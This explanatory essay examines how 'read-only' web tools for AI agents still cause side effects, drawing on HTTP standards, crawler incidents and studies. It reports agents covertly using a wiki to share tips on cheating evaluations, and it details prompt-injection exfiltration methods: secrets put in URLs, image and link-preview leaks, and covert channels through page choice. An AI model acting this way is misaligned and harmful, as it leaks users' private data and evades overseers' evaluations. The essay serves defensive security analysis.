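# Why read-only web access for AI agents is not free of side effects

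## What read-only web access is and why agents are given it

Read-only web access lets an AI system look things up on the web but gives it no way, or no intended way, to post, buy or delete anything there. Most systems that get it are agents, which are AI models that work through a task over many steps by choosing and using tools. An agent comparing train fares, for instance, will run a search, open a handful of pages, open a few more if the first ones disagree, and write up an answer. That job doesn't seem to require changing anything on the web, so the developer leaves out the ability to do so and calls the access read-only.

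Developers give agents web access to help with two limitations of language models. A model learns from text collected up to some date, so it has no information about anything later, and it sometimes produces fluent statements that are false. Current pages can supply newer information, and an agent that quotes its sources gives the reader something to check.

The "read-only" label matters because a developer who believes that a tool cannot change anything has little reason to make a person approve each use of it, and may let hundreds of copies of an agent use it unattended. If the belief is wrong, nobody is watching when the tool does change something. Whether it is wrong depends on the details of how a web page gets from a server to a reader.

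### One request, from the agent to the server and back

Suppose an agent needs the Sunday opening hours of a town library. The model cannot access the network itself, so it writes a line of text containing the name of a tool and a web address (URL), and ordinary software around the model reads that line and sends the request. The URL gives the name of the site, a path to a page, and often a question mark followed by values for the site's software to use, such as `?branch=north&day=sunday`. Whoever composes the URL can put any text in the path and the values, and all of it reaches the server, the computer that handles the site's requests.

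The agent's software connects to the server and sends a short message that begins with a method, a word for the kind of request. The GET method is conventionally used to retrieve a page, and a browser sends it whenever someone types an address or clicks an ordinary link. POST is conventionally used to submit or change something, such as a comment or an order, and the submitted material travels in the body of the message. HTTP, the standard that governs these messages, classes GET as a "safe" method, meaning that the client does not ask for any change, although one may still occur.

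The headers come after the method. They are lines of extra information about the request, and one of them may hold a cookie. A cookie is a small piece of text that a server sends to a browser on one visit and that the browser sends back on later ones. Without a cookie or something similar, the server can't reliably tell that the request for page two comes from the visitor who just asked for page one. When a person logs in, the site typically issues a cookie with a long random value and treats every request containing that value as coming from that person until they log out or the cookie expires. This period is called a session. The browser sends the cookie with GET requests as well as POST requests, so a request to read something can carry the user's authority.

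The server then produces the page. For some pages, this involves little more than sending a stored file. Very often, though, the request starts a program that reads the values at the end of the URL, consults a database, perhaps adds a line to a log or raises a visitor count, and assembles the page. The site's developers wrote that program, and nothing technical prevents them from writing one that deletes a record when it receives a GET request. The reply carries a status code (200 for success, 404 for a page that does not exist) and the page's content, which the agent's software usually strips down to text for the model. A request that changed nothing and a request that cancelled somebody's booking can look exactly alike to the agent.

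A side effect is any change a request causes outside the agent, other than returning the page. This definition is deliberately broad. It covers an edited article, an email that a site sends because someone opened a link, and a line in the log. A side effect that alters the data a site keeps, such as a cancelled booking, is a state change. Almost every live request (one that goes to a real web server at the moment the agent asks) has some side effect, so the practical question is which side effects anyone has reason to care about.

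The text a web page returns is also a hazard, because a model receives it in the same form as its user's instructions, as text in its input, and does not always keep the two apart. Prompt injection is text in a page or document that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. For example, the author of a recipe page could include an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI reading the page to open a certain URL with the user's email address added to the end. An agent that complies has still only read two pages, but a stranger chose the second one, so a developer cannot assume that an agent will send only the requests its task calls for.

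### Search tools, fetch tools and browsers

Developers apply the read-only label to tools that differ considerably in what they can send. The narrowest is a search tool, which sends the model's query to a search engine. The engine returns titles, addresses and extracts from an index it built earlier. The search company receives the query, but the sites in the results receive nothing at that moment.

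A fetch tool takes a URL, retrieves the content there and returns it to the model. The model can't use it to press buttons or fill in forms. The source of the URL matters a lot. A developer can let the model compose any address, or accept only addresses that have already appeared in search results or the user's message. A developer can also answer the request from copies collected beforehand, so no live request goes to the site.

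A full browser, like the one a person uses, runs the scripts in a page, and those scripts send further requests that the agent never asked for. It also loads images, sometimes from other companies' servers, stores cookies, and lets the agent click, type and submit forms. Because these actions are possible, any read-only restriction has to come from an instruction to the model or a filter on its outgoing messages.

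### Limiting access in order to limit power

Read-only access reflects a more general idea, that people can limit what a capable system does by limiting what it has access to. This idea is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that talk of "intelligence" has muddled the discussion of AI risk and that the property at stake is power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". In these terms, the fear about advanced AI is that rising capability will lead to rising power, and rising power to humans losing control. In their account, people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about keeping very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, the effort to ensure that even a very powerful system would not act against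 human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they want to keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power instead.

Many of their methods come from older fields, including least privilege from computer security, the principle that an actor should have only the resources its task requires, and the practice of making state-changing actions reversible from the study of how people use computers. They put much less faith in having a person approve every action, since in most settings this loses much of the benefit of automation and the person ends up approving actions without properly checking them.

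Read-only web access looks like an application of least privilege. By Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, it would give an agent no power, because the agent can learn about its environment but not modify it. No one would need to approve its actions, either, so it seems the mildest permission a developer could grant. But an access control works only if the person setting it knows what the access permits. Being able to reverse changes doesn't solve this problem, because nobody undoes a change that the system recorded as a page view.

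Their confidence in control also depends on their expectation that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than humans working with the help of AI. They grant that building a vast superintelligence and then keeping it in a box would be terrifying. The early argument over giving language models web access was largely about this kind of confinement.

### WebGPT and its two commands that reached the outside world

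*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI system that came close to what developers now call read-only access. OpenAI further trained GPT-3, a large language model, to answer open-ended questions using a text-only browser. At each step the model received a written summary containing the question, the text of the current page and the number of actions left, and had to reply with one command. It could send a query to the Bing search engine, follow a numbered link, find a phrase in the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. Any other output used up an action but had no other effect. Searching and following links were the only commands that reached anything outside the browsing environment, while most of the others just moved the model through material it already had.

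The team had two good reasons to use the web. Search engines already indexed many current documents, so there was no need to build a new retrieval system. Quoted passages also made the answers far easier to grade, because a human rater can judge whether a source supports a claim much more easily than whether the claim is true. Only two of the model's commands reached the web, yet raters preferred the best model's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on the Reddit forum that supplied most of the questions 69% of the time.

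Nakano and colleagues also included a short section on the risks of live access. They gave the example of a model that could fill in forms, which might edit a Wikipedia article to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. It would not need to have seen a human do this. The team trained some versions with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever scores well, and they thought that if a model happened to do this once, training would probably reinforce it. In its announcement of the system, OpenAI also wrote that the two commands it did allow, sending queries and following existing links, "can have side-effects".

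WebGPT's developers judged the risk from its web access to be very low. The model could only send queries to Bing and follow links that already existed on the web, so an action like editing Wikipedia was "not directly available" to it. They acknowledged that a capable enough system might use this access to gain greater privileges, but WebGPT seemed far too weak to do so. They added that the burden of proving web access safe should grow as models improve, even during training, and suggested tripwire tests to catch a model exploiting its access early on.

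For a question-answering model of 2021, that verdict looks fair. It rests partly on the model's weak capability, which the team themselves said would not last. Weak capability also protects only against a model that exploits its access, by design or through training, and a clumsy model can still cause a side effect by accident. The verdict also rests on the restriction to existing links, which does not weaken as models improve but assumes that a link is harmless to follow because somebody else put it there.

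### The objection about GET, and the argument over boxes

Readers soon noticed that weakness. In an online discussion of the announcement, someone asked whether OpenAI had just let GPT-3 "out of the box", a common metaphor for giving an isolated AI system access to the outside world. One person replied that OpenAI had no artificial general intelligence to let out. Another commenter took following links to mean that the environment sent only GET and HEAD requests (HEAD asks for the headers without the page), never POST or DELETE. Under the standards, a GET should have no consequence worse than some wasted bandwidth, but the commenter objected that in practice a GET does all sorts of things on many websites.

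As evidence, the commenter pointed to browsers, which used to fetch links before anyone clicked them so that pages would appear faster. Browsers became much more cautious about this, the commenter said, because too many users were accidentally logging themselves out, deleting files or banning people. The example is a problem for anyone who relies on a model being too weak to do harm, because a browser that fetches links ahead of time has no goals or cunning and still caused damage.

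A longer dispute was about whether limits on access are worthwhile. One critic described WebGPT as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet" with minimal safeguards. The critic objected to the direction of training models in a setting that rewards agency and is full of permanent side effects, but did not think WebGPT itself was dangerous. The project's lead had already answered a version of this worry, arguing that systems need less access to do harm as they become more capable, so only heavy restrictions add much safety, and those greatly hinder research. The lead thought it better to let the problems surface while the stakes are low, but did propose one bright line, that researchers should think carefully before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects.

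The critic thought this sounded like rejecting a precaution because it was inconvenient, and added that even partial restrictions should help somewhat. A third participant, whom the team had consulted early on, considered web access minor compared with the opportunities any useful system must have. This participant also feared that trust in the box would itself do harm by leaving people comfortable with dangerous systems as long as those systems stayed inside it.

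All three were arguing about how useful a limit is when it holds. The objection about GET is narrower. It concerns whether read-only access holds as a limit at all, so one can accept it with any view of superintelligence.

By 2026, developers could no longer rely on models being too weak to cause harm through read-only access. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI's agents had used a largely dormant programming wiki as a message board for tips on cheating in evaluations, much like the Wikipedia example from five years earlier. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* treated the episode as a warning to businesses that "nominally read-only access" is not a complete security boundary. Other agent traffic has been closer to read-only. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged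 with US government websites*, reported that OpenAI's models had read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites, and that the company found no changes to the commission's data or systems.

The label "read-only" doesn't distinguish these cases, so it makes more sense to ask four questions about each request. What does it change on the server? What does it reveal to whoever receives it? If it includes a cookie, whose authority does it carry? And how does it burden or harm other people, both those who run the site and those whose information is on it? The library lookup is harmless on all four counts, but a GET request with a different path, a longer query string and somebody's session cookie may not be.

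## When a request to read a page changes something

Much of the confidence in read-only web access comes from the HTTP standard's description of GET as a "safe" method, but the standard has qualified that word from the beginning.

### What "safe" means in the HTTP standard

The convention goes back to HTTP/1.0, published in 1996 as RFC 1945. (RFCs, or Requests for Comments, are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes its standards.) The passage appears in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *12.2 Safe Methods*. GET and HEAD should never mean anything beyond retrieval, so that a browser can alert people before it sends something riskier, such as a POST. According to the next paragraph, nobody can ensure that a server produces no side effects when it answers a GET, and some sites' side effects are considered a feature. The important point, according to the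 passage, is that the user did not request the side effects and so is not accountable for them.

RFC 2068, the first version of HTTP/1.1, kept all of this almost word for word, as *9.1.1 Safe Methods* in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia shows. RFC 2616, which replaced it, softened "should never" to "SHOULD NOT", and people later argued at length about the change.

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), published as RFC 9110, is the current standard. It defines a method as safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", so the client neither requests nor expects any state change on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden. The definition does not prevent a site from doing something harmful when it receives a GET, but the client did not ask for that behaviour and is not accountable for it.

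Fielding gives two examples of safe requests with side effects. Most servers add a line to a log file after every request, whatever the method, and this counts as safe even though the log might fill the available storage and crash the server. Clicking on an advertisement also sends a safe request, which will often charge the advertiser's account. That goes well beyond the server's own bookkeeping, because a third party loses money. An agent comparing train fares may open a sponsored result and cost a company money for a click that no person made, even though the agent has only read a page by the standard's definition.

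HTTP defines safety by what the client requests rather than by what happens. Rose (2017), writing to the mailing list of the group that maintains HTTP, reads the clause as leaving the judgement to the client alone, presumably because the client cannot know what the server is doing. That seems right, since the client cannot see the program that answers its request.

The distinction still has a practical purpose. Fielding explains that it is meant to let search engines' crawlers, and browsers that fetch pages ahead of time, work "without fear of causing harm". This depends on site owners' cooperation. Software for editing web pages often puts the action in the address, as in `page?do=delete`, and the standard requires the owner to disable any such action for GET requests if it is unsafe.

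This duty is easily mistaken for a fact about how websites behave. Brocklehurst (2015), in *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, quotes the definition, including the part about harmful behaviour, but still ends by asking readers to remember that "GET requests don't have side effects." This is good advice for someone building a site, but a developer who gives an agent access to other people's sites needs to know whether the builders of those sites followed it.

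### Why sites let a GET request act

Many builders used links for actions that change data, often because links are convenient. A plain link can only send a GET; to send a POST, the page needs a form or some JavaScript. If a page lists forty messages that can each be deleted, forty links are much less trouble than forty small forms. A commenter on *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the software company 37signals' blog Signal v. Noise, made roughly this case. He thought nobody should put anything drastic behind a link, but that links were useful for smaller actions and that more developers would use POST if it were less unwieldy. Another commenter challenged the rest to name one piece of forum software that did not use a link for logging out.

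Some of these effects are hard to separate from reading. One developer in the same discussion had built systems that locked a record when someone opened it for editing, so that two people could not change it at once. A program that opened every record in turn would lock everyone else out, even though it had only made read requests.

Confirmation links are designed to change something when they are opened. When someone signs up for an account, the site emails them a URL containing a long, unguessable value, and opening it proves that they can read mail at that address. *A preliminary study on the adoption and effectiveness of SameSite cookies* describes this as the normal way to validate an account. A careful site might show a confirmation button on the page that opens, but a simple one treats the visit itself as confirmation. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize each message in their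 inbox. If the agent opens the links, it may confirm an account that a stranger created with the user's address. It may also use up a link that works only once, so that the user later finds it has expired.

The third cause is harder to see because the page contains no link that anyone could follow by mistake. Some web frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build sites, put the values from a request's body and its URL into a single collection. If the site also lets a GET request reach the code that handles a form, opening a URL with the right values at the end has the same effect as submitting the form.

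Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026), in *When POST Becomes GET*, checked popular frameworks for both conditions. Plain PHP and some configurations of Spring MVC and ASP.NET Core readily meet both. In Laravel, Flask and Rails, a developer must first open the form's address to both methods. Django and Express keep the two sources of values separate, which makes the mix-up less likely. A developer can therefore write a form that uses POST, as the convention recommends, and never learn that GET also works. An agent that only follows existing links would probably not discover this either, but one that composes its own URLs could.

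### Crawlers that deleted what they read

The earliest accidents involved search engines. A Google employee, writing at ImperialViolet (2005), recalled a website, "a kind of proto wiki", with a link at the bottom of each page that read "Delete this page". Google's crawler followed every link on every page and so deleted the site. The owner asked Google for his website back, and the employee believed that Google had recovered the pages from the copies its crawler made. The employee wrote that no one did that sort of thing any more, but that people hadn't really learned.

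In a better-known case, staff at a government website spent months moving their old content into a new editing system, and all of it vanished on the sixth day after the launch. Bruce Clay's *Search and Destroy* names the developer as Josh Breckman and credits the story to Alex Papadimoulis. According to the extract reprinted in Muffett's *The Spider of Doom*, the site tried to keep strangers out by checking for a cookie that marked visitors as not logged on and using JavaScript to send those visitors away. Both measures relied on the visitor being a person with an ordinary browser. Google's crawler kept no cookies and ignored the JavaScript, so it followed every link it found, including the ones titled "Delete Page".

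These stories have been retold several times, and some details may have been embellished. *Mythweb...beware the googlebot* (QuimaxW, 2009) is more direct evidence because the post includes a line from the server's log. QuimaxW had a home server for recording television and had left its web page open to the internet. The log shows Google's crawler sending a GET request for an address containing `delete=yes`, followed by the channel and start time of one recording. The crawler followed every such link and deleted all the recordings. QuimaxW accepted the blame for not securing the server, and had never thought that a search engine might find it.

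### Google Web Accelerator

Strangers could reach the controls on all of those sites. In May 2005, Google caused similar damage on pages that only logged-in users could see. This is the best-documented example of the problem that the WebGPT commenter remembered from browsers.

Google Web Accelerator was a program that people installed on their own computers. It fetched the pages behind the links on whatever page someone was reading, so that the next click would seem instant. Two days after its release, 37signals published a warning on Signal v. Noise. Users of Backpack, one of the company's web applications, had been reporting that their pages were disappearing. The company could not explain this until it found that the accelerator was opening links such as "delete this" on users' behalf. The accelerator could reach those links because it fetched what the logged-in users could see.

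The "Are you sure you want to delete this?" box that developers put in front of such links did not help, because it was JavaScript that ran when a person clicked. The accelerator requested the link's address directly, so the box never appeared. Any safeguard that runs in the page and not on the server has this weakness. An agent's fetch tool, which doesn't run a page's scripts, would bypass it in the same way.

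Others reported similar trouble. One person said that the program had deleted important sales leads from a company database. Another could not use webmail because the accelerator kept following the sign-out link as soon as he signed in. Not everybody could reproduce the behaviour. Some testers found that the program fetched only links the page had marked for fetching, or links under the mouse pointer, so exactly what made it open a given link remains unclear. One commenter suspected a different fault, in which Google's cache showed people pages meant for somebody else. eWeek reported that Google was working on the caching problem and that 37signals had started blocking the program after it set off critical functions. A few users had complained of deletions, but the known damage was fairly small.

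Much of the discussion was about who was at fault, and that argument centered on the edit in RFC 2616. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that the official definition of "SHOULD NOT" allows that there may be valid reasons to do the thing anyway. David Heinemeier Hansson, a developer at 37signals, thought a login was widely accepted as such a reason, since crawlers had never been able to get past one. On his own site, he compared the program to a faulty car in *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*. Bicking complained that some people paid too much attention to HTTP and too little to "The Web That We Have". Commenters on the other side replied that a site that deletes things on a GET is broken.

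The accelerator came back later, and in Bicking, in *Google at it again*, the complaint is that Google had made the problems worse.

### Mail scanners and the unsubscribe link

The standards body changed the design of unsubscribe links because software was triggering them by accident. Newsletter senders can put a web address in a hidden part of the message, the List-Unsubscribe header, and a mail program can use it to show its own unsubscribe button. Opening the address was supposed to take the reader off the list. But anti-spam software often automatically opens every address in a message to check for malicious content, so readers stop getting newsletters they wanted.

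Levine explains that senders could not fix this on their own because they have no mechanical way to tell whether a request came from a scanner or a person. Many therefore made the unsubscribe address open a confirmation page, which a person would complete and a scanner would not. This prevented accidental unsubscribes but, as the Certified Senders Alliance's *One-Click List-Unsubscribe Header* (2017) points out, also broke the unsubscribe buttons in mail programs, which could not complete the extra step.

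The IETF's *RFC 8058 on Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (2017) gives senders a way to distinguish a user's request to unsubscribe from a scanner's automatic fetch. When a user wants to unsubscribe, the mail program sends a POST request. The document's first draft described what the scanners did as "unintended malicious behavior", although they were doing their job.

RFC 8058 is a good argument for taking the GET convention seriously. Where a sender follows it, a tool that can only send GET requests should not unsubscribe anybody through the List-Unsubscribe header. However, it does not cover the ordinary unsubscribe link at the bottom of the message, which may still work on a single visit. Senders also only moved to POST because they had complaints showing that a particular kind of program was causing harm, and most sites have had no such prompting.

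### How many sites do this

Two studies give some idea of how often sites break the convention, although they count different things.

Compagna and colleagues studied attacks that trick a browser into sending requests with its user's login. They needed examples of requests that changed something, which are hard to collect automatically, so they used two sets that researchers had labelled by hand. Another team built the larger set in 2017 by exploring 51 highly ranked sites that offered a login, and found 924 state-changing requests. The smaller set, from 2019, added 67 requests from 23 sites. Of the 991 requests, 126 used GET, or nearly 13%. About 30% of the GET requests in the larger set were logouts, which are annoying but rarely serious. The researchers thought that most of the GET requests should have been POSTs.

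Popular sites used the method meant for reading in roughly one in eight of the cases where they let a logged-in user change something. The sample is small, getting old, and limited to big sites. Smaller sites might well be worse, but the study can't show that.

Golinelli and colleagues tested how often a site's POST requests would also work as GETs. They took the 10,000 highest-ranked sites on a list from May 2026. An automated browser visited up to ten pages of each site without logging in, filled in forms, pressed buttons, and recorded the resulting POST requests. Their software then resent each request as a GET, with the submitted values in the URL, and compared the two replies. Some addresses return the same page whatever values they receive, so the researchers also sent a GET with no values. They counted a case only if the full GET matched the original reply and the empty one did not.

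On 407 sites, at least one POST request also worked as a GET. That is 4.1% of all the sites, but the browser had recorded POST requests on only 3,200 of them, and the software could convert and test at least one on 2,734. The 407 sites are 14.9% of those 2,734. The empty GET ruled out 1,782 apparent matches and left 1,228. A reviewer checked 30 of the remaining matches by hand and confirmed all of them.

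Much of this is harmless. Nearly a third of the matching requests were for searching or filtering, which are proper uses of GET, and another 15% were for visitor analytics. About 9% looked like part of a login process. The researchers sorted the requests using rough clues, such as words in the address, and they caution that a matching reply does not prove that anything changed on the server. But their software also skipped requests that looked destructive, to avoid doing damage, and never logged in, so it missed many of the requests that would matter most to someone worried about agents.

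One smaller test is more worrying than the overall figure. Sites often put a secret random value in their forms and reject any submission without it, to make sure the request came from their own page. Among 115 requests carrying such a value, the researchers found seven, on two sites, where the server rejected a false value sent by POST but accepted it in the equivalent GET. Presumably somebody assumed that a GET couldn't change anything and so didn't need protection.

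Neither study shows how often an ordinary link changes something that matters when an agent opens it without a login, which is the figure a developer would most like to have. The rate is probably low, but even a low rate may be a problem at scale. If one link in 100,000 caused a harmful change (an invented number), a company whose agents opened a million pages a day would cause ten such changes daily and would most likely hear about none of them.

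### When the agent wants the effect

The wiki episode of 2026 differs from the cases of the crawlers, accelerators and scanners, which had no information about what the links did. Agents with nominally read-only web access made more than 15,000 edits to a public wiki that anyone could change, according to the outside researchers whom Nolan cites. Fielding's example of an action contained in a URL also comes from wiki software, but Nolan does not report which method the agents used to make the edits. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards but, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), did not immediately answer a request for further details. Volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* cautions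 that much of this has not been independently confirmed.

Agents that leave messages for one another do so deliberately, whatever method they use. The accountability clause excuses a client because it did not ask for the effect. That applies to Google's crawler, which requested `delete=yes` for the same reason it requested everything else: the link existed. But an agent that opens a URL in order to post a message asks for a state change and expects one, so it fails both halves of the standard's test even though it sends a GET request. The server receives the same request whether or not the client intends the effect, so a filter that allows only GET requests can't tell the two cases apart.

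Some cases between these two are harder. Suppose an agent wants to know the fee for cancelling a hotel booking, and opens a link labelled "Cancel this booking" hoping the next page will mention it. The agent isn't trying to cancel anything, but the standard requires that the client not expect a change, and anyone who can read that label has some reason to expect one. The crawler's excuse was that it couldn't understand the words. A language model can, so the excuse gets weaker as models get better at reading.

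A model that had learned in training to edit a page, as the WebGPT team feared, might never produce anything resembling a plan to change it. It would open the URL that makes the edit because similar choices had scored well in the past, and they had scored well because of the changes they caused. It seems fair to say that the model chooses the URL for its effect, though the standard's terms, requesting and expecting, were not meant for this case.

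In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction to open a URL chosen for its side effect, and the agent that opens it may not know about that effect. The standard's excuse, that the client did not request the change, more or less applies to the agent. But the attacker did want the change, and caused it through a tool that its developer regarded as read-only.

The standard has also changed whom it excuses for side effects they did not request. The 1996 text excused the user, while the current text excuses the client, meaning the software. This hardly matters with a browser, because the software does what the person clicks, but an agent can do things its user never requested. If a user asks for train fares and the agent deliberately posts on a wiki along the way, the old wording would still excuse the user, but the new wording would not excuse the agent. Neither text mentions the developer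 who decided to leave the agent unsupervised.

### Whose fault it is, and whether the tool is read-only

Many web developers would reply that the site is at fault. Search Engine Roundtable's *GoogleBot Deletes All Of Webmasters Content; Site Owner's Fault* makes the point in its title. A site that deletes a page when it receives a GET, without checking who sent it, would eventually have lost that page to some crawler. The current standard supports this reply more firmly than the text people quoted in 2005. Willison could read "SHOULD NOT" as allowing exceptions, but Fielding writes that an owner "MUST" disable unsafe actions for safe methods, and warns that automated programs will otherwise cause "unfortunate side effects".

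This is mostly right about who is to blame. It is weaker where the agent chose the URL for its effect, since a site's carelessness doesn't excuse an agent's deliberate use of it. It also does little for the people who bear the loss. The readers who were unsubscribed from mailing lists had not written the unsubscribe page, and Backpack's users had not added the delete links.

But even if the site was entirely to blame, the government office's pages were still gone. Calling a tool read-only is a claim about what happens when someone uses it, and that claim can be false no matter who is at fault. The agent's developer can also do little about the cause. Someone who runs a single website can find the links that delete things and change them to forms, but a developer who gives an agent access to the whole web is relying on millions of strangers to have done so already.

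A developer can truthfully say that a tool limited to GET requests doesn't request changes, as long as the agent never chooses a URL because of what loading it will do. To promise that the tool causes no changes, the developer would have to know how every site the tool can reach responds to a GET request.

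## How a web address carries information out

Even if every website followed the HTTP standard exactly and no GET request changed a site's data, requesting a page would still send the site a message, because the server receives the whole URL. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that sites commonly store these URLs in their logs.

The HTTP standard classifies a read-only request as safe even if the server logs it, but the log entry is enough for exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who isn't meant to have it. If an agent requests a URL with a password at the end, the server's owner can read the password in the log, even if the page doesn't exist.

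### Who sees which part of a request

Suppose an agent is helping someone who takes lithium and wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe. It searches the web, picks a result and requests `https://www.example.org/interactions?drug=lithium&with=ibuprofen`. Several parties learn something from this, though not all the same thing.

To find the server, the agent's software first sends the name `www.example.org` to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of site names, and gets back a numerical address. Whoever runs the lookup service, often the user's internet provider, learns the site's name but not the rest of the URL. Nearly all sites then encrypt the connection, which hides the path and the values from anyone along the route. But the messages that set up the encryption usually include the site's name in readable form, and an internet provider or an employer's firewall can also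 detect when data moved and roughly how much.

The site's owner learns the names of both drugs and the network address the request came from. If a full browser opens the page, the companies that supply the page's images and scripts receive requests too.

Some links go through a redirecting service, such as a link shortener or click counter, which replies with a second address for the software to open. The service receives the first URL and the final site receives the second, and some services copy text from the first into the second. An agent can therefore appear to contact a well-known site while its message goes to a different one.

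The search provider receives the text of the question, and usually the questions before and after it. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) point out in *MosaicLeaks* that a browser extension or a proxy that logs traffic may see the same sequence of queries.

The site's name can also carry a message. The owner of `example.org` can accept any text in front of the domain, and the owner's name server normally answers lookups for names that nobody has looked up recently. The owner could therefore learn about the drug from a lookup for `lithium.example.org` before the agent's software requests any page.

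### From a hidden instruction to an outgoing request

Prompt injection lets a stranger decide what the message contains. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), researchers built and ran a simple attack of this kind. Their agent had access to a company's private documents and a web search tool. They put part of Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence on their own page and hid instructions in it.

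When the agent retrieved the page, the model followed the hidden instructions and looked up sensitive information in the company's documents. It then put that information in a URL on a server the attackers controlled, and requested the URL with the same web search tool that had retrieved the page. The server logged the request, so the attackers could read the information in the log.

The developer had allowed every step, since the agent was supposed to search the documents and retrieve web pages. A filter that blocks everything except GET requests would have let both web requests through. The attackers never had to contact the company's own systems.

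Willison has collected dozens of reports of such attacks. He calls the combination that makes them possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and some way of sending data out. A read-only web tool supplies the last two. A developer who adds one to an agent that can already read someone's email has therefore combined all three, possibly while thinking of the tool as the cautious option. Willison considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest of the three to remove, but removing it is awkward with live web access because the request that fetches a page also sends the data.

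### Requests that nobody chose to make

In that attack, the model used its web tool, but other software also sends requests based on what a model writes. Many chat programs display images in the model's replies, and they load each image by requesting its address. An attacker who can make the model write private data into that address receives the data as soon as the reply appears on the user's screen.

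Willison reported two such cases in 2026. In the first, a user asked Superhuman AI, an email assistant, to summarize recent mail, and an instruction hidden in one message made it send the contents of dozens of others, including legal and medical ones, to an attacker's Google Form. The program loaded images only from approved addresses, but `docs.google.com` was one of them, and Google Forms saves data that arrives in a GET request. Trying to load an image therefore leaked the user's mail and also changed data on a server. Superhuman fixed the problem.

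The second case was Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. The emails could contain images from outside sites, and opening an email sent requests to those sites. An attacker could use these requests to obtain links for downloading the user's files.

Messaging apps create a similar risk with link previews, the small boxes that show a page's title and picture beneath a link. Something has to request the page to make the box. Willison (2024) described the danger in Slack and Discord and passed on a remedy from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who noted that a program posting to Slack can turn off previews for its links.

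*Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security firm PromptArmor, explains why link previews make an existing attack worse. An attacker who gets an agent to post a malicious link must usually wait for the user to click it, but if the app previews links, the data leaves as soon as the agent's message arrives. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular agent that people can use through messaging apps, was vulnerable by default on Telegram. Users can turn the previews off by adding one line to OpenClaw's settings.

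An agent can leak data this way without a web tool. It could read the hidden instruction in an email and put the link in its reply, and the messaging app would then load the link automatically. A filter on the agent's web traffic would not catch that request.

### An experiment with automatic previews

Link previews can also deliver the hidden instruction to the model. Many assistants automatically fetch a link someone mentions and add the page's title, description and text to the model's input. Lan, Kaul and colleagues tested how often an attacker could exploit this in *Silent Egress* (2026). They call the method implicit prompt injection because the user neither asks for the preview nor sees the text containing the instruction.

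The team, who work at eBay, ran everything on their own machines with invented secrets. Their agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and the user always asked it to summarize a page. They placed the instruction in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. The agent received the page either directly or through redirects, and the instruction was to send the secret either in one request or in four pieces. They ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

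In 423 of the attack runs (88%), at least one request reached the attacker's server. No requests reached it in 120 comparison runs with harmless pages. When the agent had to send only one request, the attack worked in 238 of 240 runs, and neither the location of the instruction nor the use of redirects made much difference. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked normal, so someone who checked only the answers would have missed nearly all of the thefts.

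Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable, and a request got through in 185 of 240 runs. But it also helps the attacker, because a filter looking for a complete password will not recognize four characters of one. According to Lan and colleagues, splitting reduced the share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data from 96.7% to 26.3%. They report 15.8% for the first three requests together, which can't be right by their own definition because those three include the first. The simple counts of successful runs seem safer to rely on.

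The team acknowledge that the conditions also favoured the attacker. The secret was in plain view in the model's input, the system prompt contained little besides the format for using tools, and the software passed on the page's text without cleaning it. The team argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but the study tested only one model. Given these limitations, 88% is not a reliable estimate of the rate for a commercial assistant.

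### How much fits in an address

We can use information theory to work out how small the pieces in the four-piece attack can get. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

An agent that can write its own URLs can send information in them. At least 64 characters can go into a URL unaltered: 26 uppercase letters, 26 lowercase letters, ten digits, the hyphen and the underscore. Since 64 is 2 to the sixth power, each freely chosen character carries 6 bits, and a thousand carry 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes. That is enough for a home address, a few passwords and a paragraph of someone's medical history in one request.

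Suppose the developer forbids the agent to write URLs and lets it open only 64 pages. The agent can't add any text, but it still chooses which page to open, and that choice conveys 6 bits. In general, opening one of N pages conveys log₂ N bits. An attacker who can read the site's logs only needs to assign each page a meaning in advance and include those meanings in the hidden instruction. A random 16-digit number has 10¹⁶ possible values, which is about 53 bits, so the agent can send it in nine visits.

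| What the agent may open | Bits per request | Requests needed for a random 16-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Any URL with 1,000 free characters | 6,000 | 1 |
| One of 1,048,576 fixed pages | 20 | 3 |
| One of 4,096 fixed pages | 12 | 5 |
| One of 64 fixed pages | 6 | 9 |
| One of 2 fixed pages | 1 | 54 |

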